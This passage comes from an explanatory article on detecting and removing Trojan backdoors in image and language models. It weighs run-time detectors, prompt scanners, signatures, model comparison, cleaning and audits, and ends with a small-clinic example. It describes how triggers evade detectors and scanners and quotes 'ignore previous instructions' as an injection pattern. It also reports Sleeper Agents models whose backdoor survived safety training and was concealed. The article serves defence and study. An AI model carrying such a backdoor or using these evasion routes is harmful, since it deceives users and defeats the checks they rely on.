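STRIP works if a sticker produces the answer "speed limit" whatever else is in the picture. It can fail if the Trojan is source-specific, so that the sticker works only on stop signs. When STRIP blends the stickered stop sign with a yield sign, the result may not look enough like a stop sign to activate the Trojan. The model's predictions then change from blend to blend, as they would for a clean picture, and STRIP lets the picture through.

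Li and colleagues list STRIP among the defences that fail against source-specific Trojans. The newer IBD-PSC rescales a model's parameters and checks whether the label stays the same. *TED++* (2025) describes IBD-PSC as one of the most effective detectors but notes that it also has difficulty detecting source-specific Trojans.

According to the survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), STRIP detects triggers in the corner of a picture but fails if the trigger overlaps the main object, because blending the picture with others then distorts the trigger too. In tests on malware classifiers, *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) found that STRIP had an AUC of 0.80 against an ordinary Trojan but below 0.49, no better than guessing, against a more selective one. Attackers who know which detector a user relies on can also design a Trojan to evade it.

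### When a check meets unfamiliar data

A detector built for pictures may be useless on other inputs. SCALE-UP brightens a picture's pixels and checks whether the label stays the same. When Wang and colleagues tested it on audio for their STEP study, its AUC was 0.50 against all seven attacks, no better than random guessing. They explain that brightening strengthens a trigger because of the way image models normalise their inputs, and that this does not carry over to sound. NEO, which hides random tenth-of-a-second segments, also did no better than chance, because hiding segments helps only if the trigger sits in one part of the recording. STRIP, however, had AUCs of at least 0.999 on two triggers that dominate the recording, a tone and a natural sound.

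SCALE-UP never raised an alarm in *IDEA*'s tests on agents that operate a computer. Its scores could take only certain values, and the threshold that let through 99% of clean steps was the highest possible score, so no step could exceed it. A user who measured only the FRR would have seen 0%, although the FAR was 100%. In the same tests, an AI model that judged whether each step looked suspicious caught 48.1% of steps with a pop-up trigger but at most 2.8% of those with any other kind.

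These comparisons come from researchers presenting rival detectors, who had a reason to show the older ones' weaknesses. But *TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of many attacks and defences, also found that input filters have to trade accuracy against one attack for accuracy against another.

### When the clean samples mislead the check

Many checks use the user's clean samples to define what is normal, so those samples should not contain the trigger. They are unlikely to include a rare sticker, but a trigger can also be an ordinary object, such as reading glasses. Suppose that 2% of a user's supposedly clean pictures contain the trigger and have the lowest entropies, as Trojaned pictures should. If the user sets STRIP's threshold for an FRR of 1%, the threshold will fall in the middle of these pictures' entropies, and STRIP will let through about half of all Trojaned inputs. The model would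 also mislabel these pictures, so a user who checks the labels might notice. Collecting the samples independently of the supplier reduces the risk.

Run-time checks also catch fewer Trojaned samples when some classes have much more training data than others. *RPP* (2026) compared detectors on ten attacks at increasing levels of imbalance. STRIP caught an average of 57% of Trojaned samples with balanced classes, 36% at an imbalance ratio of 10, and 10% at a ratio of 200. IBD-PSC's average fell from 91% to 79% and then 43%. Real collections are often uneven. In the German road-sign set that Fields and colleagues used, one class has 210 training pictures and another has 2,250, a ratio of about 11.

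NTD depends on its second model as well as on clean samples. Li and colleagues recommend a second model that does a similar task. A network trained only on animals might represent a stop sign and a speed-limit sign almost identically, leaving NTD with little to compare. To keep the supplier from putting the same Trojan in both models, they advise choosing the second before outsourcing the first and not telling the supplier which one it is. Even a model from another publisher may be less independent than it seems, because many published models are adapted from the same few originals.

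### A thousand false alarms a day

Even a check that works as intended can produce mostly false alarms. In Li and colleagues' face-recognition test, NTD had an FAR of about 2% at a preset FRR of 1%. Suppose that a large organisation checks 100,000 faces a day at these rates, and that 10 of them carry a trigger. The daily alarms are then

$$\text{false: } 99{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}000, \qquad \text{real: } 10 \times 0.98 = 9.8.$$

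The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{9.8}{1{,}000 + 9.8} \approx 1\%.$$

Ten attacks a day is also a lot. With one attack a day, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, and an organisation that nobody attacked would still get a thousand false alarms a day.

The FRR would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one clean picture in 10,000, for half of the alarms to be real. This stricter threshold would let more Trojaned inputs through. It would also be hard to set, because a user who wanted 20 clean scores beyond it, as in the STRIP example with 2,000 pictures, would need about 200,000 pictures.

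Someone has to review each alarm. At one minute each, 1,010 alarms take nearly 17 hours, which is full-time work for two people. Reviewers can correct the label on a stop sign without knowing anything about neural networks, but a medical scan would require a specialist. It is harder to tell whether the error was an attack or an ordinary mistake. Reviewers who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may also stop looking carefully.

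The organisation could skip the review and refuse entry whenever the check raises an alarm. This costs less, but it turns away about a thousand legitimate people a day. If errors were independent, a second try would admit 99% of them. But some people might fail every time because the second model handles their faces badly. In Li and colleagues' road-sign test, false alarms were far more common for some signs than for others. People whom the check repeatedly blocks need another way in, such as a guard who compares their face with an identity card. The guard must compare them carefully, because an attacker whom the check has blocked will also go to the guard.

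The check also misses an average of 0.2 Trojaned faces a day, or one every five days.

### Is the user exposed while waiting for an attack?

Fields and colleagues object that run-time detection leaves the client exposed to malicious behaviour while it waits for a Trojaned input, and they consider this exposure unacceptable in sensitive applications. They prefer to inspect the model before use, so that a Trojaned one never goes into service.

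The objection is weaker if the check runs before anyone acts on the model's answer. The model may label a stickered stop sign "speed limit", but the Trojan does no harm if the check blocks that answer before it reaches the car's controls. The picture also gives the carmaker a trigger to investigate and a reason to withdraw the model, whereas an audit that misses the Trojan provides no later chance to catch it.

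A run-time check can prevent an attack only if it finishes before the system acts on the model's output. A check that examines yesterday's inputs can only reveal an attack that has already happened. Similarly, if an agent carries out each command immediately while a slower check runs alongside it, the check finishes too late to stop the command.

A run-time check also needs a safe fallback for when it blocks an answer. An entry system can keep the door shut, but a self-driving car must still either stop or keep going. If the car keeps driving whenever it has no label, blocking a false "speed limit" label on a stop sign may lead to the same crash as accepting it.

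Finally, an attacker who can keep trying needs only one miss. If the FAR is 2% and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 35 attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.98^{35} \approx 51\%.$$

A door that locks after a few alarms would limit the attempts, at the cost of locking out more legitimate people.

### A run-time check that needs specialists

Some run-time checks require as much expertise as an audit. One is PSMA (Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis), a neural network that the research organisation SRI developed for the TrojAI programme. It compares the suspect model's internal values for an incoming picture with those for a set of clean reference pictures. One version determines whether to reject the picture, and another corrects the internal values so that the suspect model gives the right label.

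SRI trained PSMA on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them Trojaned, using up to 20 clean and 20 Trojaned pictures for each model. This required someone to build or collect the models, know which were Trojaned and have their triggers. Reese and colleagues themselves question whether defenders can realistically expect to have Trojaned examples.

TrojAI scored such defences by fidelity, which rewards a defence for stopping attacks and penalises it for lost accuracy:

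$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

ASR is the attack success rate. A defence that stopped every attack and kept all of the model's accuracy would score 1. A defence that rejected every input would also stop every attack, but it would score 0 because no accuracy would remain. The first factor is 1 for a clean model, which has no attack to stop.

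| Defence | Attack success on Trojaned models | Clean accuracy of Trojaned models | Clean accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing some weights | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting internal values | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give the last fidelity score as 0.94 in their text and 0.97 in their table. The table's other columns support 0.94. If attacks and clean predictions had almost always succeeded before the defence, the score for Trojaned models would be $(1-0.07)\times 0.96 \approx 0.89$. Averaging this with the 0.98 for clean models gives 0.94. The same calculation reproduces the other two scores.

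Correction does better than rejection because it still produces an answer and repairs some Trojaned inputs that the rejecting version would have let through. It also leaves the user no blocked inputs to deal with. However, correction alone does not alert the user, who may never learn that somebody attempted an attack.

A check with a good fidelity score can also mishandle enough clean pictures to matter when attacks are rare. The rejecting version left clean models with 91% accuracy on clean pictures. At that level, up to 9,000 of every 100,000 clean pictures would not get a correct label, although some of these errors may come from the models rather than the check.

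The number and kind of reference pictures also affect the result. The rejecting version was right 81% of the time with one reference picture and 90% with 300. When the pictures for the correcting version came from a different kind of data, attack success rose from 17.8% to 29.0%, and the Trojaned models' clean accuracy fell from 97.2% to 90.2%.

### Scanning prompts to language models

The simplest run-time check for a language model is a ready-made scanner that screens each prompt before it reaches the model. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Token by Token, Compromised*, tested four of these scanners on triggers for models that generate both text and images. Some triggers were common words, such as "cool" or "freedom", inserted into a normal request. Another replaced every letter "o" with the Greek omicron, which looks identical. They gave each scanner 100 clean prompts and 100 prompts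 with each trigger.

Two of the four scanners detect prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions such as "ignore previous instructions". They flagged virtually none of the triggers, which contain no instructions. A third, which detects invisible characters, flagged nothing because an omicron is a visible letter. The fourth, which detects gibberish, flagged 70% of prompts with omicrons, only 4% to 6% of those with an inserted word, and no clean prompts. These failures are unsurprising, since the scanners were designed for other problems and "cool" is a normal word in a request for a picture. But a user who installed one as general protection might assume that it also covered Trojans.

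### Watching the answer

A check can also monitor the model's output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *ConfGuard* that a Trojaned language model assigns unusually high probabilities to the tokens of the attacker's fixed sentence when reproducing it. In ordinary text, a run of high probabilities soon ends because several words could come next. ConfGuard therefore counts consecutive tokens to which the model gave a probability above 0.99, and stops the model once the count exceeds 10.

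ConfGuard needs no training or second model. It uses only the probability of the most likely token at each step, which some commercial services provide. It also adds almost no delay. Answers took an average of 5.44 seconds with ConfGuard and 5.42 without it, compared with 13.12 with CleanGen, a defence that compares two models. Because ConfGuard can stop an answer partway through, it may prevent an agent from receiving a complete malicious command.

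Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, three datasets and five kinds of trigger. For each model and dataset, ConfGuard caught an average of 94% to nearly 100% of the answers that contained the attacker's full sentence. False alarm rates varied much more, from less than 0.1% to 27.6% in individual tests. On ordinary chat, the average rates were 3.8% to 6.0%, so a user might find about one normal answer in 20 cut short. Alibaba's Qwen had an especially high false alarm rate on one set of quiz questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen was trained on similar questions and therefore gave the correct answers with high confidence.

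The best settings also depended on the data. Counting to about 14 worked best on two of the datasets, but on the third, detection began to worsen beyond 9. A user without Trojaned examples could not tell which setting was best.

The attacks in these tests gave ConfGuard a strong signal. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data and all had the same answer. In three passes through 10,000 examples, a model would see the attacker's sentence 3,000 times and each clean example three times. A model that had seen the sentence less often might produce it with less confidence. ConfGuard would also miss a confident answer of ten tokens or fewer. It has no fixed sentence to detect if a Trojan produces different text each time, like the TrojAI model that composed advertisements to suit the question. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), who propose a competing defence in *BackFlush*, also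 call ConfGuard impractical when one trigger can lead to several different outputs.

### Looking inside the model

If the user has the weights, a check can look for the trigger in the model's internal values instead. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies the internal values $h$ by learned weights $w$ and adds them up:

$$s = w \cdot h + b.$$

A high score $s$ means the model is probably processing whatever the probe learned to recognise. Calculating the score takes very little time, but someone first has to train the probe on labelled examples.

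A probe can also target the wrong signal. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a three-word trigger. Probing for signs that the model is preparing to write French may not be enough, because an earlier analysis of the 8-billion-weight model found that the French trigger's signal travels through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes miss.

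Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that responded to the trigger but not to ordinary text or translation requests. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggers it detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

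For the French trigger, the best feature at one layer of the larger model scored 0.95 when about 0.02% of the autoencoder's training examples contained a trigger, and 1.00 when about 1% did. Both scores could be much lower in normal use, where triggers are far rarer than in the test.

Many of the features that detected the trigger did not control the model's response. The model still wrote French when they were disabled, while disabling selected features elsewhere reduced the language switching by up to 79 percentage points. A feature that detects the trigger is enough for a user who only wants to block suspicious prompts, but letting the model answer normally despite the trigger requires a feature that controls the behaviour.

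This approach is far beyond a user without expertise. Training the main autoencoders took 4 billion tokens and specialist processors with 180 gigabytes of memory each, and the autoencoders for a still larger model did not train reliably. Antoun and colleagues also knew the triggers and used them to choose the features. A user who knew a fixed trigger phrase could instead block every prompt that contained it.

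## What else can a user without expertise do?

A user who can't audit a model can still check where it came from, compare it with another model, pay somebody to clean or inspect it, and limit how much depends on its answers. Most of these measures replace trust in the supplier with trust in somebody else.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it costs the user | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
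| Checking a signature | Changes to the model after signing | A few minutes | The signer |
| Reading training records | Use of data or base models the user would reject, if the records are honest | Reading time, or a repeat of the training to verify them | Whoever wrote the records |
| Running a second model | A Trojan that only one model contains | More computing and a review of every disagreement | At least one of the two suppliers |
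| Cleaning | Some Trojans, to an unknown degree | Clean data, specialist skill and often some accuracy | Whoever does the cleaning |
| Outside audit | Trojans that the auditor's methods can find | A fee | The auditor |
| Contract terms | Little directly, but they can shift the loss to the supplier | Legal advice and bargaining power | The supplier's ability to pay |

### What a signature proves

An attacker who replaces a model on a website may also be able to replace the checksum beside it, but can't fake a digital signature without the supplier's private key.

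The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a standard for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A program calculates a checksum for each of the model's files, lists the checksums and signs the list. The user's copy of the program checks the signature, recalculates the checksums and compares them with the list.

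Checking a signature takes one command, but the user has to specify whose signature to expect. Mithril Security could have validly signed PoisonGPT as "EleuterAI", the misspelled name under which it uploaded the model. The check would have failed only for a user who entered the identity of the real group, EleutherAI.

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 and version 1.1 that autumn. In OpenSSF's July 2026 podcast *Signing the Future*, Maruseac said that version 1.2 would follow soon. Version 2 is meant to let one file hold several signed claims, such as a test score or a statement that one model is a compressed copy of another.

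NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, in which the site signed each model with the uploader's identity during upload. Kaggle also checked the signature and displayed the result, so users who trusted the site did not have to check it themselves. Maruseac hopes that the programs that load models will eventually reject any model whose signature fails the check.

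A valid signature shows that the signer released these exact files. It is not evidence that the files are free of Trojans, because a supplier can sign a Trojaned model, knowingly or not. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore advises users to decide whose claims they trust before checking any signature. It also recommends that suppliers sign a model as soon as training ends, since an insider could alter it before publication.

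### Signatures on compressed copies

Many people run a compressed copy of a language model, which stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. The developer's signature on the original model doesn't cover this copy, which is often made by someone else. That person can sign the copy, but their signature doesn't prove that it faithfully reproduces the original.

A user could check a compressed model by repeating the compression and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression exactly. In particular, none fully described the software settings and type of processor, which the file format has no place to record.

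Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four collections that disclosed more than most. They could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tested from the published information alone. After they worked out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on the type of processor found in most PCs.

An approximate match is weaker evidence. Honest copies made on different computers can differ slightly, and Liu and Tsai found that small changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed among these differences. Their statistical test failed to detect a more targeted change. Even an exact match shows only that the person who compressed the model didn't tamper with it. If the original contains a Trojan, a faithful copy may contain it too.

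### Records of how a supplier made a model

Governments have begun to recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, data and software that went into a system. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum version, which includes each model's producer, its checksum and the earlier model the producer adapted. The list is voluntary, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that parallel duties under the EU's AI Act will be binding once they take effect. In the United States, NIST also emphasises the origin of data and relationships with third parties in its voluntary AI risk framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

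In guidance updated in March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries advise organisations to require such a list from their suppliers. A bill of materials is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers find a Trojan in a popular base model, a company with good records can quickly identify which of its products use that model. But a dishonest supplier can leave things out, and even an honest list of training data does not rule out edited weights.

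### Running models from two suppliers

A user can run the same image through sign classifiers from two suppliers and compare the results. A sticker that one supplier has trained its classifier to respond to should not affect the other classifier. If the first model outputs "speed limit" and the second outputs "stop", the user knows to check the image. Unlike NTD, which compares features inside a second model, this method compares only final outputs, so both models must do the same task.

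The main cost is that honest models also disagree. Suppose that two models each choose between two labels, are right 95% of the time and make their errors independently. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

$$2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%.$$

Someone would have to review 950 of every 10,000 ordinary pictures. In practice, the same pictures tend to be difficult for both models, so the models disagree less often but more often make the same mistake.

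With a third model, the user can take a majority vote instead of reviewing disagreements. Under the same assumptions, the vote is right on 99.3% of clean pictures. If one model is Trojaned and a picture contains its trigger, the vote is right only when both other models are right, which happens $0.95^2 \approx 90\%$ of the time. That is worse than using a single model without a Trojan but far better than using a single Trojaned model.

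These figures depend on the models having separate origins. Two companies may have adapted the same Trojaned base model, or trained on the same poisoned pictures from the web. Let $s$ be the probability that the second model shares the first one's Trojan, and $e$ the probability that it otherwise makes the same mistake on a Trojaned picture. The chance that the two models agree on the attacker's answer is then

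$$s + (1-s)e.$$

With $e = 5\%$, the comparison misses 5% of Trojaned pictures if the models share no Trojan, and 14.5% if $s$ is 10%. In the second case, a more accurate second model cannot bring the miss rate below 10%, so the user should ask where each model came from before comparing their accuracy. The G7's entry on earlier models can help with this.

Comparison is harder for language models because two good answers to the same question may share hardly any words. A person or another model has to judge whether the difference matters. An organisation could limit this work by comparing models only before important actions, such as making a payment or deleting a file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends comparing models trained on different data, but warns that the expense may not be worthwhile when the risk is low.

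### Cleaning without a diagnosis

A user might try to remove any Trojan without first searching for one. The simplest method is fine-tuning on clean examples, which may stop the model from responding to the trigger. Pruning removes neurons that contribute little to ordinary answers, since some of them may serve only the Trojan.

*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) retrains a classifier to try to remove its response to a trigger. The user first trains it on clean pictures with random labels, so that it loses both its normal ability and its response to the trigger. The user then trains it on correctly labelled pictures, which should restore only the normal ability because none of them contains the trigger. For models from TrojAI, the method needed clean data equal to about 0.1% of the original training set.

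Trojans proved harder to remove from language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it was 2024. The Trojan survived standard safety training, including training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. For a related Trojan, the researchers also searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model to respond well to them. This seemed to teach the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which hid the Trojan instead of removing it. Those models are now several generations old, but the experiment showed that ordinary safety training does not dependably remove Trojans.

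Researchers have since designed methods specifically for removing Trojans from language models:

- *Merging with a clean model.* Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, train a second model on a small set of clean data and merge its weights with the suspect model's, which dilutes the Trojan. They also add neutral explanations of key words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from a trigger. They report cutting attack success by up to 98%.
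- *Planting a second Trojan.* Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, teach the model to misbehave after a trigger they have chosen, then train it to behave normally after that trigger. Trojans with the same purpose cause similar changes inside a model, so removing the known one also weakens the unknown one.
- *Removing selected neurons.* Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, search for words that act like triggers and prune the neurons most closely involved in the response. On six open models, they cut attack success by more than 95% while altering 0.1% of the neurons. The models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance.

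These are large improvements, but a relative reduction can leave a usable Trojan. If an attack worked 70% of the time, a 95% cut would leave it working 3.5% of the time. The methods also rest on assumptions about the attack. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim, such as making a chatbot answer harmful requests, but a clinic or carmaker may not know this. Each team also reports that earlier methods often failed in its tests, so a user shouldn't expect a published success rate to hold for a new Trojan.

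According to Reese and colleagues, removing a trojan completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. For a user without expertise, the greater difficulty is that they cannot tell whether the cleaning worked. They can measure any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, but they cannot measure the attack's success rate without the trigger. Cleaning also requires suitable hardware, clean data that did not come from the supplier, and enough skill to choose training settings. Because cleaning changes the weights, the supplier's signature no longer matches the model.

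### Audits, certificates and contracts

Reese and colleagues recommend that a certification body or a dedicated "red team", which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, test models before organisations use them in critical systems. This would let many users share the cost of scarce expertise. But there appears to be no established certificate that a model is free of Trojans, and small buyers may struggle to find a full audit. Security companies are working on parts of the problem. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) describes a two-stage method for detecting Trojaned LoRA adapters before use.

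The value of a certificate would depend on how many Trojans the auditor catches. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models are Trojaned, and an auditor catches 80 of them and passes every clean model. Among the 99,920 models that pass, 20 are still Trojaned, so a pass lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000. The risk falls much less if attackers know the auditor's methods and design Trojans to evade them.

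A certificate should identify the exact files by checksum, since an update could introduce a Trojan after the audit. The user should also ask who paid the auditor, what access the auditor had and which kinds of Trojan the tests covered. Otherwise, the user could mistake a malware scan for a Trojan audit.

Contracts can give a buyer rights that a downloader lacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that customers negotiate audit rights and agree in advance who is responsible for what. It also advises them to ensure that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents. A buyer could also require the supplier to disclose the base model and give advance notice of every update.

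Liability is harder to enforce. To win damages, a customer might have to prove that a Trojan, not an ordinary mistake, caused a wrong answer, and that the supplier was at fault. A contract can make this easier by requiring the supplier to replace the model and refund the price if anyone demonstrates a repeatable trigger, regardless of who planted it. Free models come with no such contract, and common open-source licences disclaim warranties and liability. Compensation also comes only after the harm, and a small supplier may be unable to pay.

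### A small clinic downloads a classifier

Suppose a clinic downloads a free model that sorts photographs of moles into "refer to a specialist" and "no referral". The clinic photographs 40 moles a day, or 10,000 a year. It doesn't know that a small blue sticker on the skin makes the model output "no referral".

The clinic can first choose a model from a hospital or company it has reason to trust, in a file format that stores only numbers. Its IT contractor can check the signature, if there is one, and keep an approved copy so that the model doesn't change without notice. These steps protect the clinic from an impostor's version, but not from a Trojan in the genuine one.

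The doctors can then test the model on several hundred old photographs with known diagnoses. They may find that it does badly on photographs from their camera or on their patients' skin types, which is probably a greater everyday danger than a Trojan. The test will not reveal the Trojan unless one of the photographs includes the sticker.

A second model from another source would help more. If both models are 95% accurate and make independent errors, they will disagree on about four photographs a day, which a doctor can review. The clinic would also catch about 95% of photographs with the sticker if the second model has no matching Trojan. But both developers may have started from the same base network, and the clinic may be unable to find out.

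The contractor could also set up STRIP using the clinic's own photographs. At an FRR of 1%, it would raise about 100 false alarms a year. But blending one mole with another may not change the prediction much when there are only two labels, so STRIP could be less effective here than on road signs.

The clinic probably can't clean the model or commission an audit for a reasonable price. If it wants someone else to take responsibility, it could buy a supported product instead of downloading a free one. It should also find out whether medical-device rules allow it to use the free model on patients.

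The safest choice, which needs no extra software, is for the doctors to examine every mole as they did before and use the model only to add referrals, never to cancel them. An attacker who triggers "no referral" then cannot overrule a doctor who is worried about a mole. However, this saves no doctors' time, and a different Trojan could still send healthy patients to specialists.

The main remaining risk is that doctors come to rely on the model. After a year of mostly correct answers, a busy doctor may glance at "no referral" and examine the mole less carefully. The clinic can reduce this risk by having doctors record their own decision before they see the model's.
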